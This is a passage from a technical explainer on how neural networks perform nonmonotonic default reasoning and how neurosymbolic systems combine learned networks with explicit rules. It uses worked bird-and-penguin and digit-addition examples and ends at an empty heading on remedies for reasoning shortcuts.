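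Balkenius and Gärdenfors treat a pattern of activity as a proposition. The proposition holds in any state where every unit is at least as active as the pattern requires, so a pattern with more activity carries more information. "A and B" takes the higher of the two activations at each unit, and "A or B" takes the lower. If units are only on or off, "A and B" consists of all the units active in either pattern, and "A or B" consists of those active in both. "A and B" includes the units from both patterns because a thing that is both red and large has the features of red things as well as those of large things.

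To find out what follows from A, they clamp A's pattern and let the network settle. A typically implies B, written A ⇒ B, if the settled state contains B's pattern. Without clamping, the network may switch off part of its input. In the bird network, bird ⇒ flies holds, but "bird and penguin" ⇒ flies does not. Adding the second premise removes a conclusion, so the inference is nonmonotonic.

The network handles negation less well. It has no pattern for "does not fly", and an inactive unit means only that the network has no positive information. Balkenius and Gärdenfors suggest adding a second set of units for the negations, each active when its partner is inactive, but they leave the idea for later work.

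### Four laws

The laws come from logicians who studied reasoning with exceptions in the 1980s, and Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor organised them into systems in 1990. Four of the laws matter most for networks. The symbol ∧ means "and".

| Law | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | A ⇒ A | Every premise implies itself. |
| Cut | If A ⇒ B and A ∧ B ⇒ C, then A ⇒ C | A conclusion can serve as a further premise. |
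| Cautious monotony | If A ⇒ B and A ⇒ C, then A ∧ B ⇒ C | Adding a premise that already followed removes no conclusion. |
| Loop | If A₀ ⇒ A₁, A₁ ⇒ A₂, …, Aₖ ⇒ A₀, then A₀ ⇒ Aₖ | If propositions in a circle each imply the next, the first also implies the last. |

Cautious monotony is a restricted form of weakening, the classical rule that conclusions survive any new premise. Under cautious monotony, conclusions survive a new premise if that premise already typically follows from the old ones. Sparrow typically implies bird, so adding bird to sparrow keeps every conclusion drawn from sparrow. But bird does not typically imply penguin, so the rule does not guarantee that "flies" still follows from bird after adding penguin.

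Chaining also works only in a restricted form. Penguin ⇒ bird and bird ⇒ flies both hold in the network, but penguin ⇒ flies does not. Deriving it by cut would require "penguin and bird" ⇒ flies, which is false. So each step in a chain has to take account of all the earlier premises, whereas in classical logic a lemma can be used without them.

The bird network obeys cut and cautious monotony because, once clamping sparrow has activated bird, clamping bird as well does not change the settled state. The same conclusions therefore follow with or without the extra premise.

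Loop holds because the network has no cycles. Units in the first layer receive no input, so they are inactive unless clamped. If clamping A₀ yields A₁, then A₁'s first-layer units are all among A₀'s. A₂'s are among A₁'s, and so on around the circle back to A₀, so all the patterns have the same first-layer units. The second layer then gets the same input from the first whichever pattern is clamped, so the same argument applies to it and then to each later layer.

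### When the order of events decides

Networks with two-way connections can break these laws. Balkenius and Gärdenfors give a counterexample in which units 1 and 4 excite each other with a weight of 2. Unit 1 excites unit 2 with a weight of 1, and unit 4 excites unit 3 with a weight of 3. Units 2 and 3 inhibit each other with a weight of −10.

Clamping unit 1 immediately excites units 2 and 4. Unit 2 is already suppressing unit 3 by the time unit 4 can excite it. Clamping unit 4 instead leaves unit 3 active and unit 2 suppressed. Units 1 and 4 therefore imply each other but lead to different conclusions. This violates reciprocity, the law that propositions which typically imply each other have the same consequences. Since reciprocity is equivalent to cut and cautious monotony together, at least one of those also fails.

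The network goes wrong because it gets stuck in a local minimum of the energy. With units 1 and 4 active, the energy is −3 if unit 2 is also active and −5 if unit 3 is active instead. A network that starts from unit 1 stays in the −3 state because switching on unit 3 would raise the energy to 4, and switching off unit 2 would raise it to −2.

Blutner's *Nonmonotonic Inferences and Neural Networks* (2004) proves that cut and cautious monotony always hold if the network reaches its lowest energy. Suppose B holds in all the lowest-energy states that contain A. Those are then also the lowest-energy states that contain both A and B, so adding B as a premise doesn't change what the network infers. In Blutner's example, a clamped unit excites a second unit with a weight of 0.2 and a third with a weight of 0.1, while the second and third inhibit each other with a weight of −1. Activations run from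 −1 to 1, with 0 for no information. The lowest energy, −1.1, belongs to the state with the second unit fully on and the third fully off, so the network infers from the first unit that the second is on and the third is off. The state with the second and third reversed has the next-lowest energy, −0.9. The result applies only if the network finds the lowest energy, which is hard to guarantee.

Balkenius and Gärdenfors tried changing the units instead. With a mechanism called shunting, excitation has less effect the closer a unit is to its maximum, and inhibition has less effect the closer it is to zero, so one input can't completely shut out another. When they simulated the same four units with shunting, clamping unit 1 led to the same state as clamping unit 4, with unit 3 at 0.71 and unit 2 at 0.12. Every shunting network they simulated satisfied reciprocity, but they had no proof that all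 shunting networks must.

### Leitgeb's theorems

*Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets II*, by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, restates and extends a theorem from 2001. The theorem concerns networks without cycles or weights. Their units are on or off, and an inhibitory connection blocks an excitatory connection instead of acting on a unit. In Leitgeb's penguin example, a penguin unit blocks the connection from bird to flies but not the one from bird to wings, so the wings unit still turns on for a penguin. Leitgeb showed that ordinary layered networks with on-off units, such as the bird network above, settle in the same way as these networks.

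The four laws, together with two rules that bring in classical logic, are provably sound and complete for these networks. The first rule lets us replace a premise with a logically equivalent one, and the second lets us replace a conclusion with something that follows from it. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor call the combined system CL, for loop-cumulative. Soundness means that every network of the class obeys the laws, whatever its connections. Completeness means that for any consistent set of statements of the form "A typically implies B" that obeys the laws, some network draws exactly those inferences.

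To see how to build such a network, suppose there are only two possible situations. In the first, which is more normal, a bird flies and is not a penguin. In the second, a bird is a penguin and doesn't fly. Leitgeb gives each situation a unit that is active when that situation is ruled out. The pattern for a proposition therefore consists of the units for the situations in which it is false. An always-active unit excites the unit for the second situation, but the unit for the first blocks that connection when it is active.

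"Bird" is true in both situations, so it clamps neither unit. The penguin-situation unit becomes active, which rules out that situation and leaves the bird that flies. "Penguin" is false in the flying situation, so it clamps that situation's unit on. The block then keeps the other unit off, which leaves a penguin that doesn't fly. Unlike the bird network, this one reaches the negative conclusion explicitly.

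The construction may need a unit for every possible situation, which would mean about a million units for 20 yes-or-no properties. Leitgeb treats the connections as fixed and mentions learning only as a natural extension.

Leitgeb's second set of results links stronger and weaker systems of laws to other kinds of network.

| Network | System | Laws beyond reflexivity, cut and cautious monotony |
|---|---|---|
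| Cycles allowed, if the inputs that stand for propositions settle | C | none |
| No cycles | CL | loop |
| No cycles, and units that carry meaning can only switch one another off | P | loop, reasoning by cases |
| No inhibition | CM | full monotony |
| No inhibition, with stricter rules for representing "or" and "not" | M | full monotony, contraposition |

Reasoning by cases is the step from "A typically implies C" and "B typically implies C" to "A or B typically implies C". Balkenius and Gärdenfors had already shown how it can fail. Let A consist of units 1 and 2, and B of units 2 and 3. Units 1 and 3 each excite unit 4 strongly, while unit 2 inhibits it weakly. A and B therefore each activate unit 4, but "A or B" consists only of the shared unit 2, which inhibits unit 4.

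Contraposition turns "if A then B" into "if not B then not A", and modus tollens relies on it. It isn't valid for defaults. From "birds typically fly", it would infer "things that don't fly are typically not birds". That may be true, but the first statement doesn't guarantee it, since the only flightless things in a town might be penguins.

### Networks without inhibition

Changing the weight from penguin to flies from −1 to 0 removes all inhibition from the bird network, so new premises can never remove a conclusion. The network then satisfies the demand for certainty, but it infers that penguins fly.

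Its behaviour now matches forward chaining, in which a program starts with some facts and applies if-then rules until nothing new follows. The rules here are "if sparrow then bird", "if penguin then bird" and "if bird then flies". If a unit needs two inputs to reach its threshold, it corresponds to a rule with two conditions. If either input is enough, it corresponds to two rules. Every unit is either fully on or fully off, so activation doesn't fade along the chain, and a network with enough layers can chain these rules to any fixed depth.

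With inhibition, the corresponding program needs rules such as "flies if bird and not penguin". Here, "not penguin" means only that the program cannot derive "penguin". Leitgeb gives translations in both directions and proves that the network's settled state matches the program's conclusions. A bird therefore flies by default when the input doesn't mention penguins, so the conclusion depends partly on the absence of information.

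Like Shastri and Ajjanagadde's network, this one has only one-way connections, so it does not infer that something is a bird because it flies, but it does not support modus tollens either. It also mostly lacks variables. Balkenius and Gärdenfors treat a pattern with more activity as an instance of a pattern with less, and the added activity as the value of a variable. This needs far fewer units than Smolensky's tensor products, but a pattern cannot contain another copy of itself, so the network could not represent "Bill believes that John believes that Mary left" by putting one belief inside another.

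### A logic for learning

Neither Balkenius and Gärdenfors nor Leitgeb let their networks learn. Kisby, Blanco and Moss (2022), in *The Logic of Hebbian Learning*, added a symbol for one application of Hebb's rule and proved several laws about it. One law, which they call "no surprises", is that if B is typical for the network after it learns A, then the network's expectations before learning already included that B would be true after learning A.

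Their example also concerns penguins. At first the network wrongly infers that penguins fly. It has an input unit that responds to black-and-white colouring and a hidden unit that inhibits flying, and the weight between them starts at −2. Orcas, zebras and pandas each activate both units, the inhibitory one through strong connections of their own. With a learning rate of 1, each of these animals raises the weight by 1. After the network has been shown one of each, the weight is 1, which is enough for a penguin's colouring to activate the inhibitory unit. The network then no longer infers that penguins fly, but it still infers that birds do.

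Association has corrected a mistake here, but only because someone had supplied a unit that inhibits flying and connected it to the right animals. The network would also now wrongly infer that magpies can't fly, because its input pattern for a penguin is just "bird" and "black and white", and a magpie would have the same pattern.

The example also contradicts one of the properties the paper lists, that a Hebbian update can only add to what an input activates, because strengthening an excitatory connection to an inhibitory unit can remove a conclusion.

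### Enough sparrows make penguins fly

In 2024 the same three researchers proved a stronger result about a simpler kind of learning, in which the network repeats Hebb's rule until further repetition makes no difference to its inferences. Schultz Kisby, Blanco and Moss, in *What Do Hebbian Learners Learn?*, give a number of repetitions that is always enough:

k = (t − n·m) / η, rounded up, and at least 1

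Here t is the threshold, n is the number of units, η is the learning rate, and m is the lowest total of the negative weights into any one unit. After k repetitions, the strengthened connections can outweigh any inhibition in the network.

For example, we can train the original bird network on sparrows with a learning rate of 1. The threshold is 1 and the network has four units. The only negative weight is the −1 from penguin to flies, so m is −1 and k = (1 + 4)/1 = 5. Clamping sparrow activates bird and flies, so Hebb's rule adds 5 to each of the three connections among these three units.

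| Connection | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| sparrow → bird | 1 | 6 |
| bird → flies | 1 | 6 |
| sparrow → flies | 0 | 5 |
| penguin → bird | 1 | 1 |
| penguin → flies | −1 | −1 |

A penguin still activates bird, and flies now receives 6 − 1 = 5, well above the threshold. The network infers that penguins fly, although the training included no penguins and did not change the inhibitory weight. The formula gives more repetitions than necessary. One would have been enough, because it raises the bird-to-flies weight to 2, and 2 − 1 = 1 reaches the threshold.

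Showing the network penguins afterwards makes the problem worse. A penguin now activates both bird and flies, and Hebb's rule strengthens connections between all active units, including those active by mistake. Another five repetitions raise the penguin-to-flies weight from −1 to 4, which turns the exception into a positive association.

Schultz Kisby, Blanco and Moss use a similar case in *Reduction Axioms for Iterated Hebbian Learning* (2024). They build a network in which birds typically fly and penguins don't, then train it on puffins, which share many features with penguins. After this training, the network infers that penguins fly.

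### The reduction theorem

Their main theorem makes it possible to calculate what a network will infer after this training without carrying out the training. Let Prop(S) be the set of units that are active once the network has settled with S clamped. Let Reach(S) be S together with every unit that a path of connections leads to from S, whatever the weights. The symbol ∪ joins two sets and ∩ keeps only what they share. After training on A, clamping B activates exactly these units:

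Prop(B ∪ (Prop(A) ∩ Reach(Prop(A) ∩ Prop(B))))

For training on sparrows and then clamping penguin, the calculation runs from the inside outwards:

1. Prop(sparrow) is {sparrow, bird, flies} and Prop(penguin) is {penguin, bird}. They share {bird}.
2. Reach({bird}) is {bird, flies}.
3. Both of these units are in Prop(sparrow), so both remain.
4. Adding penguin gives {penguin, bird, flies}. Clamping these three activates nothing further, so this is the final state.

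The theorem assumes that every unit is connected to every unit in all later layers, even if some connections have weight 0. Under that assumption, B now activates everything that A activated in the layers after the earliest one where the two patterns meet.

Therefore, no choice of initial weights could have protected the exception. Suppose sparrows activate *bird* and *flies*, penguins activate *bird*, and *bird* is in an earlier layer than *flies*. Then enough training on sparrows always makes penguins activate *flies*, however strong the initial inhibition was. To preserve the exception, a designer would have to stop penguins from activating *bird* or remove the connection from *bird* to *flies*.

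If the patterns of A and B share no active units, however, training on A doesn't change the result of clamping B. Suppose the network also had a trout unit with weights of 0 to bird and flies. Clamping it would activate only trout, however much the network was trained on sparrows.

### The same theorem as an axiom

Schultz Kisby and colleagues also express the theorem as a law of logic, which they call a reduction axiom:

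[A]TB ↔ T([A]B ∧ (TA ∨ K(TA ∨ T[A]B)))

| Symbol | Read as | In the network |
|---|---|---|
| [A] | after learning A | after repeated Hebbian training on A's pattern |
| T | typically | the units that are active after settling |
| K | it is known that | the units that connections can reach |
| ∧ | and | the two patterns joined together |
| ∨ | or | the units that two patterns share |
| ↔ | exactly when | both sides give the same units |

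In words, it is "after learning A, typically B, exactly when typically both B after learning A and either typically A or it is known that typically A or typically B after learning A." This is hard to follow, but the last column makes it easier. If "and" and "or" are read as they are in that column, which is also how Balkenius and Gärdenfors read them, the right-hand side is the theorem's formula with its parts in the same order. For sparrow and penguin, the right-hand side becomes T(penguin ∧ (T sparrow ∨ K(T sparrow ∨ T penguin))), since learning doesn't change which unit stands for penguins.

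Four simpler axioms cover the other parts of a sentence. Learning doesn't change basic propositions, and [A] can move inside "not", "and" and K. K is unaffected because training never adds or removes connections. Applying the axioms repeatedly eliminates every [A] from a sentence, turning a statement about the trained network into one about the untrained network. In this sense, the untrained network already contains all the information about what it will infer after training.

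Schultz Kisby and colleagues also prove completeness this way. If a set of laws is complete for untrained networks, adding the five axioms makes it complete for trained ones. They describe the result as the first completeness theorem for any neural network learning method, and they checked the main theorem with the proof checker Lean. But the result depends on having a complete set of laws for untrained networks. Leitgeb's laws are complete for T alone, and as of 2024 nobody had shown which laws are complete for T and K together.

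Completeness means that a designer can build a network for any consistent set of requirements, including requirements about learning, such as that the network classifies an input correctly and still does so after it has learned A. Schultz Kisby and colleagues see a use for this in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. They add that one would usually want such a guarantee at every step of training, but theirs applies only after the repetitions have finished.

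### How much depends on this version of Hebb's rule

The networks in the theorem differ from those in practical use. Their units are on or off, they have no cycles, every layer connects directly to all later ones, and only the number of repetitions limits how large the weights grow. The network's mistake about penguins might result from this last assumption. If no weight could rise above 1, training on sparrows would leave the weight from bird to flies at 1, and the network would still conclude that penguins do not fly.

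Oja's rule, which also keeps weights from growing indefinitely, protects the exception less well. Its subtracted term shrinks every weight into an active unit, including weights from units that are off. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on 50 sparrows would shrink the inhibitory weight from penguin to flies from −1 to about −0.005. A penguin would then give flies an input of 0.995, just short of the threshold. *Logical Dynamics of Neural Network Learning* (2024), a talk by the same group, lists stabilised Hebbian learning among the open problems.

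A network could also learn exceptions if Hebb's rule could produce inhibitory links, but it can't when activations are 0 or 1, because the product of two activations is never negative. *Computational principles of intelligence* (2020) proposes extending the rule so that a network forms an inhibitory link between two elements when one appears at the same moment as the other disappears. If someone sees a bird, expects it to fly, and drops that expectation when they recognise it as a penguin, the extended rule would create the link that the bird network needs.

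Values of +1 and −1 also allow negative weights, if the training data show whether each animal flies. Suppose the data contain nine sparrows and one penguin, with the penguin unit at −1 for sparrows. Adding up the products gives a weight of −9 − 1 = −10 from penguin to flies and 9 − 1 = 8 from bird to flies. A penguin's total is then −2, so the network correctly infers that it doesn't fly. But if there is also a unit for feathers, which both kinds of bird have, it contributes another 8. The total becomes 6, and the network wrongly infers that penguins fly. Each feature that penguins share with sparrows raises the total further, and Hebb's rule doesn't adjust the weights when the answer is wrong.

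The delta rule does check, and it would find suitable weights for this example because they exist. A natural next step is a logic of backpropagation, which extends the delta rule to hidden units. In 2024 Schultz Kisby and colleagues called this an open problem and their main long-term goal. Their method doesn't yet cover learning from a teacher or weights that approach a limit gradually.

Hornischer (2024) has since taken a different approach in *Semantics for Non-symbolic Computation*, treating a network's training as a dynamical system in which each step of backpropagation replaces the current weights with new ones that give a smaller error. A logic originally meant for computer programs can then be used to describe those steps, much as it would describe what a line of code does to a program's variables.

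*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) combines Hebb's rule with if-then steps in a design related to the transformer. A rule from fact i to fact j has a strength, σ(i, j), which the system increases whenever i has contributed evidence for j. As with the sparrows, a rule becomes stronger by being used, whether or not its conclusion was true. But here the changes affect the system's temporary state, while a second set of connections, fixed after training, keeps what it learned before.

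### Does Hebbian learning perform deductions?

In the sparrow example, the weight from sparrow to flies rose from 0 to 5, although nobody had presented sparrows and flight together. The network derived flight from sparrow by way of bird, which made the sparrow and flies units active at the same time. Hebb's rule then linked them directly, in effect storing the conclusion of the two-step inference.

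The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and colleagues have proposed that something similar happens in the brain. They suggest that a group of nerve cells that fire together represents a term, such as "sparrow" or "bird". The bundle of connections from one group to another represents a statement that holds with some probability, such as "sparrows are birds". Hebbian learning at individual connections would then have the effect of probabilistic deduction between statements, although no cell follows a rule of deduction.

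For example, if all sparrows are birds and 90% of birds fly, a simple probabilistic deduction gives sparrows a 90% chance of flying. This assumes that sparrows are as likely to fly as birds in general. The same calculation would also give penguins a 90% chance, so the method needs separate information about exceptions, as the bird network did.

The weights would also have to behave like probabilities, and under the plain rule they don't. The new weight from sparrow to flies was 5 because there were five repetitions. A variant, Δw = η·x·(y − w), comes closer. It changes a weight only when the sending unit is active, and with a small learning rate the weight settles near the fraction of those times that the receiving unit is also active. On the 100 days of weather from the opening example, the weight from rain to a wet street would approach 1, and the weight in the other direction would approach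 0.67. These are the conditional probabilities that a deduction needs, and they differ by direction. So the hypothesis is plausible for some forms of Hebbian learning, but it doesn't hold for Hebb's rule in general.

Goertzel and colleagues themselves point out another difficulty, circular evidence. Suppose a system concludes that an animal flies because it is a bird, then becomes more confident that it is a bird because it flies. Each conclusion supports the other without any new observation. If one piece of evidence raises the odds of a claim from 1:1 to 3:1, its probability is 75%. Counting the same evidence twice gives 9:1, or 90%, and counting it three times gives 27:1, or about 96%.

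Programs that reason with probabilities can avoid this by attaching a trail to each conclusion, which records the premises it came from. Before combining two statements, the program checks whether their trails overlap. A weight is a single number, which doesn't show whether it grew from observations or from the network's own earlier conclusions. In the penguin example, the network first inferred that penguins fly and then strengthened the link from penguin to flies on the basis of that inference.

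Goertzel and colleagues argue that the brain could manage without trails if some other mechanism controlled which inferences it makes and when. They also suggest that the scheme might handle variables through special structures that turn the weights of some connections into inputs for other cells. The network could then operate on its own links as well as on the things they connect. Both mechanisms are hypotheses about the brain, and the basic Hebbian rule doesn't provide either of them.

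## From 1994: training networks together with explicit rules

Enough training on sparrows can erase an exception about penguins when the exception exists only as a weight. Someone who already knows a rule can write it down and train a network together with it, rather than rely on the network to learn and keep it. The result is a neurosymbolic system. The main designs put the rule in the starting weights, in the training objective, or in a separate program, and this choice determines whether training can damage the rule.

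### Rules compiled into weights

Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik published KBANN in 1994. It turns if-then rules into a network's starting weights, then trains the network on examples with backpropagation. In 1999 Artur d'Avila Garcez and Gerson Zaverucha followed it with CILP, which also handles rules containing "not" and feeds conclusions back in as premises.

A single unit can represent the rule "flies if bird and not penguin" with a weight of 4 from bird, a weight of −4 from penguin and a bias of −2. The unit's output is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is its total input, because backpropagation needs a smooth response.

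| Bird | Penguin | Total input | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 − 4 − 2 = −2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | −4 − 2 = −6 | 0.002 |

If an activation above 0.5 counts as "true", the unit follows the rule in all four cases.

Training can then improve the rule. Suppose the network also has an ostrich unit, with a weight of 0 to flies, and the data include ostriches. At first the network wrongly infers that they fly. If training lowers the ostrich weight to −4 and changes nothing else, an ostrich's total input is −2, so the network no longer infers that it flies. To extract the new rule, one can check which combinations of inputs give a total above zero. Only a bird that is neither a penguin nor an ostrich does, so the rule is now "flies if bird and not penguin and not ostrich". With 20 inputs there would be about a million combinations to check,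 so extraction from larger networks needs a more efficient search. d'Avila Garcez and Odense describe compiling, training and extracting as a cycle that researchers can repeat as they get more data.

Training can also destroy the rule, and training on sparrows alone is again enough. A sparrow's activation of 0.88 is still below 1, so each example raises the weight from bird and the bias by equal amounts. Once both have risen by more than 1, a penguin's total input is above zero, and the network infers that penguins fly. Unlike Hebb's rule, backpropagation would correct this if the data included penguins with the right label. The original rule doesn't prevent the error by itself, because it only set the initial weights and bias, which training can change.

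Networks can also chain compiled rules. *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) gives an example network for the statements "C if A", "C if B" and "A". Units A and B each connect to a hidden unit, which connects to C, and all three connections have a weight of 1. The bias is 1 on A and −1 on the other three units, and a unit is active when its total input is at least 0. The network starts in a wrong state, with B and C active, and all the units update together.

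| Update | A | B | Hidden unit | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The bias on A encodes it as a fact. B switches off because no statement supports it. C switches off and then on again. It comes back on only because B was active at the start, but from then on A keeps the hidden unit active, which keeps C active. The final state matches what a logic program would derive from the three statements.

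### What it means for a network to encode a rule

Odense and d'Avila Garcez generalise from cases like this one. They map the states of a network to possible situations, then consider only the states that the network ends up in or keeps returning to. If all of these states satisfy a set of rules, the network is a neural model of the rules. It is a semantic encoding of them if, in addition, everything that holds in all those states follows from the rules.

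Without the second condition, a network that always ends with both rain and a wet street active would count as an encoding of "if it rains, the street is wet", because it never breaks that rule. But "it is raining" also holds in all its final states and doesn't follow from the rule, so the network is a neural model of the rule but not an encoding of it.

The definition doesn't require a network to settle. In one example, two units switch each other and themselves so that the network alternates forever between both on and both off. If one unit stands for A and the other for B, the network encodes "A if and only if B". The definition also covers the low-energy states of Pinkas's networks, and therefore Logical Boltzmann Machines.

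The mapping can't be arbitrary, and the simplest restriction gives every basic sentence its own unit, as KBANN and CILP do. Rules with variables then require many units. "If x wronged y, then y has a complaint against x" stands for a separate rule for each pair of people, so a town of 100 people needs 10,000 units for the premise alone. No network is large enough for an infinite domain. The alternative is to have some units specify which thing a sentence is about and another unit give the truth value. For example, two on-off units can pick out any of four objects, and a third can show whether the chosen object has some property.

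### Rules in the training objective

Logic Tensor Networks, which Luciano Serafini and d'Avila Garcez introduced in 2016, take this second approach. A predicate such as "shows rain" is a network that takes a list of numbers describing a thing, such as a photo, and outputs a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The same network works for any photo, so a rule can apply to all photos without a separate unit for each.

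The rule becomes part of the error that training reduces. One common definition gives "if A then B" a degree of truth of 1 − A + B, with a maximum of 1. If a photo scores 0.9 for rain and 0.3 for a wet street, the rule "if it shows rain, it shows a wet street" is true to degree 0.4, which leaves an error of 0.6. Training can reduce the error by raising the wet-street score, as in modus ponens, or by lowering the rain score, as in modus tollens. Changing either score in the opposite direction increases the error, so the objective reflects the rule's direction. However, a network could also satisfy the rule perfectly by giving every photo a rain score of 0, so training needs labelled photos of rain to prevent this.

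Training can't erase a rule that is part of its objective, but the trained network may still violate the rule, particularly if the data contradict it. If the objective averages over 100 photos, one complete violation adds only 0.01 to the error. d'Avila Garcez and Odense call this a soft encoding, in contrast to a hard encoding, in which the network's structure guarantees the rule. For instance, if the network's last layer always selects the category with the highest score, its output satisfies "each photo belongs to exactly one category" whatever the weights are.

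Degrees of truth also differ from probabilities. *Defining Neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) uses the sentence "happy only if there is coffee or a publication". Under the same definitions, if "happy" has degree 1 and "coffee" and "publication" each have degree 0.5, the sentence is completely true, because 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1. If "coffee" and "publication" were instead independent events, each with probability 0.5, the probability of at least one happening would be 0.75.

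### Adding handwritten digits

DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues published in 2018, uses probabilities and keeps the rules outside the network in a logic program. The standard test is to add the digits in two images of handwritten digits, when the training examples give only the sum. The program contains the rule that the sum is the first digit plus the second, and the network has to learn to read the digits.

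Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 1 and 0.2 of being a 2. For the second image, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7.

| First image | Second image | Probability | Is the sum 3? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | no | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | yes | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | yes | 0.06 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | no | 0 |

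The probability that the sum is 3 is therefore 0.62.

De Smet and De Raedt propose this kind of calculation as the general definition of neurosymbolic inference. The calculation multiplies a logic function by a belief function for every possible situation, then adds up the products. In this example, the logic function is 1 if the sum is 3 and 0 if it isn't, and the belief function is the probability that the network gives to the two readings. For a continuous range of situations, the sum becomes an integral. Logic Tensor Networks also fit the definition, with all the belief on one set of degrees of truth. The definition keeps the logic and the network separate, while semantic encoding describes a network that contains the logic. The definition covers only inference, not how a system learns.

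### How the sum trains the digit recogniser

If the training example gives the sum as 3, the usual error is −ln 0.62, or about 0.48. How this error changes the network depends on the probabilities of the two pairs that are still possible. The pair (1, 2) accounts for 0.56 of the 0.62, so its probability given the sum is 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90, and the probability of (2, 1) is about 0.10.

The first image is therefore a 1 with probability 0.90, up from the network's 0.80, and the second is a 2 with probability 0.90, up from 0.70. Seibt, De Raedt and Marra (2026), in *EM-NeSy*, proved that backpropagating the error on the sum through the program changes the network exactly as if these revised probabilities had been the digits' labels. In the usual design, the adjustment is proportional to the difference between the old and revised probabilities, so it is larger for the less certain second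 reading (about 0.20) than for the first (about 0.10).

So the program turns a label for the sum into labels for the digits. A sum of 0 can come only from 0 + 0, and 18 only from 9 + 9, so these sums determine both digits. Two images of the same digit also help. If both show a 4, the sum is 8, and a network that classifies both images as the same digit has to classify each as a 4.

### The cost of exact inference

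The table above has four rows because the network considered only two digits for each image. With all ten digits, two four-digit numbers have 100 million possible readings. Fenske, Romero Schellhorn and colleagues explain in *Mapping the Neuro-Symbolic Landscape* that DeepProbLog and similar systems first replace general rules with specific ones about the images at hand. Many systems then compile the result into a compact circuit of sums and products, so they don't have to list every reading. But the general problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and the circuit can become too large to build.

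Seibt and colleagues compared several methods on the addition of long numbers. DeepStochLog, a relative of DeepProbLog, compiles a circuit. The other two methods in the table use belief propagation, which is exact for addition. Here it works along the columns of digits and passes on only the probabilities that the next column needs, such as the chance of a carry. The standard version backpropagates through the whole calculation, while EM-NeSy calculates the revised probabilities first and then trains only the network. The table's last column is a simple prediction for a recogniser that reads each digit correctly 99% of the time and makes independent errors.

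| Digits in each number | DeepStochLog | Standard method | EM-NeSy | 99% per digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92.7% | 92.2% | 92.5% | 92.3% |
| 15 | ran out of time | 72.8% | 74.9% | 74.0% |
| 100 | ran out of time | 11.6% | 9.2% | 13.4% |

For 100-digit numbers, EM-NeSy also reduced training time from about 36 minutes to 8.5 and peak memory from 90.6 gigabytes to 35.5.

Working along the columns depends on the structure of addition. Sudoku lacks this structure because each digit shares a row, a column and a box with others, and these constraints form loops. On images of 9 × 9 grids, exact inference did not finish within the time limit. The best approximate method judged whether a grid was valid with 59.2% accuracy.

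Approximations can also make a network learn poorly. One variant keeps only the most likely explanation, which in the example would mean treating (1, 2) as certain instead of 90% likely. If an early guess is wrong, the network can end up training on its own mistake. On four-digit numbers, this variant's average accuracy was 33.4%, with a standard deviation of about the same size.

### Which part does the reasoning

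In digit addition, the network supplies premises such as "this image shows a 1", and the program meets the four demands. It keeps the directions apart, since two digits determine their sum but a sum of 3 can come from several pairs. Its inferences are certain, because the right digits always give the right sum. The close match with the last column of the table suggests that nearly all the mistakes on long numbers come from misread digits. The program also handles the variables, because one recogniser reads every image while the program keeps track of which image is, say, the tens digit of the second number. Finally, it chains steps, so a carry can pass through 100 columns without fading.

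Language models that write proofs for a proof checker later divided the work in a similar way.

The earlier designs rely more on the network. In KBANN and CILP, the weights encode the direction and chaining of rules, so training can undo both. A Logic Tensor Network learns a rule's direction and can apply the rule to new things, but it isn't guaranteed to follow the rule in every case.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

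The program can also be correct while the network misreads every image. Suppose the images show only 0s and 1s, and the label is the exclusive-or of the two digits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 always gets the label right, because swapping both digits doesn't change whether they match.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained a network on this task 20 times. Every run learned to predict the label, but 11 of the 20 had swapped the digits. The labels contain nothing that could favour one reading over the other, so the outcome was close to a coin toss.

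Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. A reasoning shortcut replaces the correct symbols with others in a way that still lets the program label every training example correctly. A logical rule depends on form, so it can't exclude a replacement that preserves the form. Names such as "zero" or "pedestrian" help people read the program but don't constrain the network.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) shows how a shortcut can become dangerous. A self-driving car learns from the rule that it must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Since either is a reason to stop, the network can classify pedestrians as red lights and still make every training decision correctly. Suppose someone then adds the rule that in an emergency the car may proceed if there are no pedestrians. If a person steps into the road during an emergency, the network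 detects only a red light, and the car drives on because it has validly applied the new rule to the false premise that there are no pedestrians.

The number of shortcuts depends on the task, the training data and the network. The swap works for two digits but not for three, because changing 0, 0, 0 to 1, 1, 1 changes the exclusive-or from 0 to 1. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) shows that two training examples are enough to exclude every wrong reading of three digits if the network reads them separately and in the same way. The swap works again with four digits. In tests of that case, *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) found that all the models predicted the label well but identified only 50% of the digits correctly.

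Addition is safe from shortcuts if the training examples include every pair of digits, but not if they leave out too many. Suppose the digits are 0 to 3 and the only training pairs are 0 with 3 and 1 with 2, which both add up to 3. The network can swap 1 and 2, swap 0 and 3, or exchange one pair for the other without changing either sum. Combining these swaps gives eight possible readings of the digits. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) also counts eight in its own addition example and traces shortcuts to symmetries like these.

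### Remedies for shortcuts

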